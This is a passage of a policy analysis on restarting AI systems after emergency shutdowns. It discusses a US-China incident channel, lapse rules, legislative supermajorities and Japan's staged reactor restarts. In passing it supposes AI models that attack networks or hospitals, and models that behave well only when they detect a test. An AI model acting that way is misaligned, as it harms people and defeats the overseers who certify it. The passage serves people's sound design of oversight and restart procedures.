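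Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. On 8 October the foreign ministry gave no date for the dialogue's first meeting and again referred the question elsewhere (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent said the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models, but he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting mentions no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

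The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Guo said in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) that China wants the United Nations to have the central role but remains willing to talk to Washington directly. In November, when a reporter asked about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). A bilateral alert channel avoids most of this disagreement because neither country has to accept common rules or a common authority.

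Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure AI channel modelled on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026)). The United States and the Soviet Union set up that hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

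Governments can also share only what they know. No government could have used a hotline to tell China whose agents had broken into Hugging Face before OpenAI itself found out. An official who receives a warning also needs the authority to freeze servers in their own country, or a way to reach someone who has it, even at night.

Trade negotiators arranged the channel, and it may depend too much on how well the two leaders get on. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that while they were both in charge "we are never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Permanent duty officers with a written procedure, working separately from the trade talks, would be more likely to keep answering each other if the truce collapsed.

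## Who decides when systems may be switched back on

After inspectors confirm that the machines are off, someone must decide when to turn them back on. Perez found no law, standard or company framework that specifies who makes that decision.

Because a model that isn't running can't do more damage, officials considering a restart usually have days to decide, whereas those who ordered the halt may have had minutes. They also have different evidence, since investigators can read the logs, compare them with a cloud provider's records and test a copy on an isolated machine. Officials need to know whether someone has found and removed the cause of the problem, because a week without incidents while the model is off is no evidence that it is safe.

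Meanwhile the pressure to restart grows. A developer whose model earned $50 million a day would lose $350 million in a week, and hospital staff would tire of working without it. Outside events can add to the pressure without making a restart any safer. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive*, reports that Japan restarted a reactor to help meet electricity demand during a global oil crisis.

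### Whether an order should lapse or stand

A law can make a shutdown order lapse on a set date unless someone renews it, or keep it in force until someone lifts it. An order that lapses puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the systems to stay off. This limits the harm from a mistaken shutdown, but a dangerous system could come back on before investigators have finished. An order that stays in force puts the burden on whoever wants the systems back on, which guards against restarting too early but can prolong a mistaken shutdown.

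Britain's emergency regulations and India's telecom suspensions expire automatically, but Lutnick's June 2026 order against Anthropic applied "until further notice", and he lifted it himself. An article from Temple University describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which set out how an emergency begins but not how it should end. An expiry date does little to limit the order if the person who gave it can renew it alone, as American presidents do with sanctions emergencies.

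Whether a shutdown order should expire by default depends on how much it covers. A society-wide halt would stop many systems that nobody suspects of anything, so it should lapse, but a single model that has attacked a network should stay off until someone clears it. One order could apply both rules, with every other system returning after a week unless the legislature votes to extend the halt.

### Restart rules in the American and British texts

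The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no standard for lifting one. The homeland security secretary could presumably withdraw an order at any time, but would have no duty to review it unless the company asked within 48 hours. Most repairs would take longer than that. A developer that fixed the fault on the tenth day could still go to the appeals court, but the judges would review the original order rather than the repair. After 60 days, the developer would have no procedure left under the bill. Congress could solve this by letting a company petition again whenever it had new evidence.

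The bill introduced in the US House of Representatives requires the company to preserve the model's weights and telemetry, which keeps a restart possible and gives investigators something to examine.

Alex Sobel's last-resort clause, published as UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), covers restarting in more detail. Before a data centre could resume, its operator would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. Skipping these steps would be an offence. But the clause doesn't specify who would judge whether the measures are good enough. An operator that only rents out servers also may not know why a customer's model went wrong, and it can't retrain the model. Its other customers might have to wait for a repair that only the developer can make.

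The High Court could cancel requirements only if officials had stepped in to enforce the operator's duties, and the clause sets no lapse date.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

In 2004 Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to stop governments from prolonging emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators voted to continue it for two or three months. After that, each two-month extension would need a larger majority: 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

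The table applies this timetable to an AI halt ordered on 1 March while Congress is sitting, with two months for the initial extension and every member voting.

| Period | Approval needed | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 March | The official who gave the order | None | None |
| 8 March to 8 May | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| 8 May to 8 July | 60% | 261 | 60 |
| 8 July to 8 September | 70% | 305 | 70 |
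| Every two months from 8 September | 80% | 348 | 80 |

If support for the halt were as narrow as in the June 2026 votes on the Iran war, the halt would survive the March vote and end in May. Ackerman expected the prospect of later votes to make presidents use their powers more cautiously from the start. He also wanted opposition parties to hold most seats on the committees overseeing the emergency, and the committees to have immediate access to the government's documents. In an AI halt, that would let people with no stake in defending the order see the evidence for it.

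Under South Africa's constitution, a majority of the National Assembly can approve a state of emergency for up to 21 days and extend it once for up to three months, but further extensions need 60%.

Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* that legislators may fear looking weak if they vote against an emergency. Repeated false alarms could also lead the public to treat each declaration as an empty political exercise. Even if each extension required a larger majority, an emergency could last hundreds of days. They also doubt that an ordinary American statute can bind Congress to supermajority rules.

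They also argue that Ackerman's scheme grants sweeping powers for a short time, when a government may need "narrow but constant power". This objection applies well to AI because a dangerous model's weights remain just as dangerous after six months, whereas panic after a terrorist attack may fade in that time. From September, 21 senators could end the halt even if investigators had found that the model was still unsafe, so a developer might find it easier to persuade them than to repair its model.

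Legislators can reasonably judge whether the country should go on without most of its AI, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a repair has worked. Ackerman's timetable would therefore work better for the broad part of a halt than for the shutdown of the model that caused it.

### Japan's reactors after Fukushima

Japan has the most experience of restarting a dangerous technology after a nationwide halt. Before the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, its 54 reactors supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Within 14 months none was running, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Two reactors restarted in July 2012, but Japan later went almost two years without nuclear power, until a reactor restarted under new safety standards in August 2015.

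By 2026, fifteen years after the Fukushima accident, operators in Japan had restarted 15 reactors. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) counts 17 other usable reactors. In March, three of these had the regulator's initial approval, six were under review and eight had not applied. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear* (2026) reported that operators are decommissioning more than 20 others.

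Three kinds of institution can block a reactor restart in Japan. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, created in September 2012, decides whether a reactor meets the safety standards. Companies have no legal obligation to get local governments' consent, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, but in practice they wait for the governor's consent. Courts can also stop a reactor at residents' request, even after the regulator has cleared it.

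| Reactor | Regulator | Other obstacles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takahama 3 and 4 | Cleared them before they restarted in early 2016 | A district court stopped them in March 2016 | A higher court freed them about a year later |
| Ikata 3 | Cleared it in April 2016 | A high court blocked it from December 2017 to September 2018 and from January 2020 to March 2021 | Back in service |
| Tokai 2 | Cleared it in September 2018 | A district court blocked it in March 2021 | Still off in 2026 |
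| Shimane 2 | Cleared it in September 2021 | Four cities, the prefectural assembly and the governor had to agree, which took until June 2022 | Restarted in December 2024 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Cleared it in December 2017, then banned it for a time over security flaws | The governor agreed in November 2025 | Restarted in January 2026 |

An extra veto is most useful when its holder examines something the others have not. World Nuclear News' *Mixed court rulings for Japanese reactors* explains that the court in the Tokai case accepted the plant's defences against earthquakes and tsunamis but blocked the restart because the evacuation plans covered too small an area. At Ikata, different judges considered much the same question, which mainly made the outcome less predictable. One high court twice blocked the reactor and twice reversed itself, and the same article reports that the dispute was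 partly about whether a volcano 130 kilometres away might erupt.

A veto also lets its holder ask for something in return for approval. *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2025* (2025) reports that before Niigata's governor approved restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, the national government agreed to pay for evacuation routes. The plant's owner, TEPCO, promised 100 billion yen for local businesses and jobs, about what it expected to earn in a year from restarting two reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor* (2026). Of these two commitments, only the funding for evacuation routes improves safety.

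When the Genkai nuclear plant was being considered for restart, eight mayors within 30 kilometres split evenly over it. It was unclear who held a veto, so local governments asked the national government to clarify whose agreement counted. Almost every town has AI users, so a law would have to settle in advance whose agreement is needed to switch AI systems back on.

The Hamaoka nuclear plant supports arguments both for and against a slow restart process. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 for clearance to restart two reactors. The regulator suspended its review in December 2025, after a whistleblower's tip had led to an investigation. In September 2026 an outside committee reported that staff had probably understated the earthquake risk in data for the regulator, under pressure from managers over the delays. The falsification began by 2012, and senior managers dismissed whistleblowers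 in 2019 and 2021. Chubu withdrew its applications the same month as the report, and its president and chairman resigned. The long review allowed time to discover the falsification before the reactors restarted, but the delays also gave staff a reason to cheat.

No major accident has followed the 15 restarts, but nobody can tell how much the vetoes contributed to that. Japan was able to wait partly because it could import gas. A country that had rebuilt its hospitals and banks around AI might have no substitute. After a wait of several years, the developer would also have replaced the model, so the approvers would have to examine its successor.

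Requiring nearly all the deciding bodies to agree, rather than all of them, could keep most of the protection with less delay. Suppose four bodies judge independently, and each approves 90% of safe restarts and 20% of dangerous ones. If all four must agree, they allow 66% of the safe restarts and 0.2% of the dangerous ones. If any three are enough, they allow 95% of the safe restarts and 2.7% of the dangerous ones. The looser rule is better unless a dangerous restart would do far more harm than a needless delay.

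### One may stop, several must agree to restart

A popular principle in safety work is that any one person may stop a process but several must agree to restart it. This prevents a single official who gives in to pressure from restarting it alone, but it doesn't account for how often halts are mistaken when they are easy to order.

In the earlier example of three officials, only about 16% of halts would be responses to real emergencies if any one official could order them, compared with about 63% if two had to agree. Suppose an independent safety check passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of dangerous ones. Under the one-official rule, a halted system that passes once has a 2% chance of being dangerous. Under the two-official rule, that chance is 16%, and a second independent pass lowers it to 2%.

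The easier a halt is to order, the less evidence officials should need to end it. A rule requiring strong evidence for a restart should apply only after a second approver has confirmed the halt. Without that confirmation, the order should lapse automatically.

Even a confirmed halt can be a mistake. Suppose two officials stop the model that sorts urgent hospital referrals, and overnight engineers trace its strange logs to a software fault. Patients could die while waiting for a panel to meet. An order that needed two approvals could instead end if either official withdrew their approval within the first day and recorded the reason. The developer would then need to persuade only one official, so this exception should be brief. Hospitals could also switch to an earlier version of the model, an option the AI Kill Switch Act tells the secretary to consider when writing the general rules.

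Whether a company should judge its own repair is a harder question, because the company usually understands the fault best. OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming work in October 2026 and decided that it had met them. The case of Chubu's Hamaoka plant shows that an outside regulator isn't enough if it relies on the company's data. The company should explain what it changed and hand over the raw records, but have no vote on the restart. The people certifying the repair should run their own tests and give employees a confidential way to reach them, since Chubu's managers were able to dismiss the warnings they received.

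If a rival country kept its systems running, ministers would face growing pressure to restart for fear of falling behind. Whether that fear justifies restarting depends on why they ordered the halt. If their own model was attacking hospitals, the rival's progress would not make the model any safer. If they had stopped a whole industry to slow a dangerous race, the halt would achieve less while the rival continued, and they could reasonably reconsider it. Technical certifiers should therefore report on safety without considering the rival, and elected politicians should decide whether to prolong the broader halt. Otherwise, fear of the rival could influence the safety report without anyone admitting it.

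### Restarting in stages

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 returned to service in steps. Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* reports that TEPCO postponed the start by a day because of a problem with a safety alarm, and that another fault stopped the reactor soon after it started on 21 January. The staged restart revealed this fault, which eight years of approvals had not prevented. The reactor restarted on 9 February. Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Reactor Restarted after Scheduled Halt* (2026) describes a planned four-day stop later that month to inspect the turbine equipment before TEPCO raised the output to full power. Commercial operation began on 16 April, 85 days after the January start.

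An AI regulator could similarly lift restrictions on a model one at a time. These could be the gradual measures that the AI Kill Switch Act tells the secretary to consider, such as slowing the model down, limiting who can use it or disabling one ability. For a model suspected of causing an emergency, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What runs | Who certifies that it may begin |
|---|---|---|
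| Isolated test | A copy with no outside connection | The government's testing body |
| Small trial | A few low-risk users, with staff checking the results | The testing body and an independent auditor |
| Limited service | Most users, with the suspect ability switched off | The regulator, using the cloud provider's traffic records as well as the developer's logs |
| Full service | Everything, including hospitals and unsupervised agents | The regulator and the officials who confirmed the halt |

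Hospitals should be the last to get a suspect model back because they would be hurt most if the problem returned. But in a society-wide halt, they should be among the first to get back models that nobody suspects. At every stage of a suspect model's return, any one certifier should be able to send it back to the previous stage without asking the others.

The small trial matters because a model may behave well when it detects a test. The number of requests in the trial matters more than the number of days. If a fault appears once in a million requests, certifiers need to watch about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A service with 10 million requests a day would reach that number in about seven hours, but a trial with 100,000 a day would take a month.
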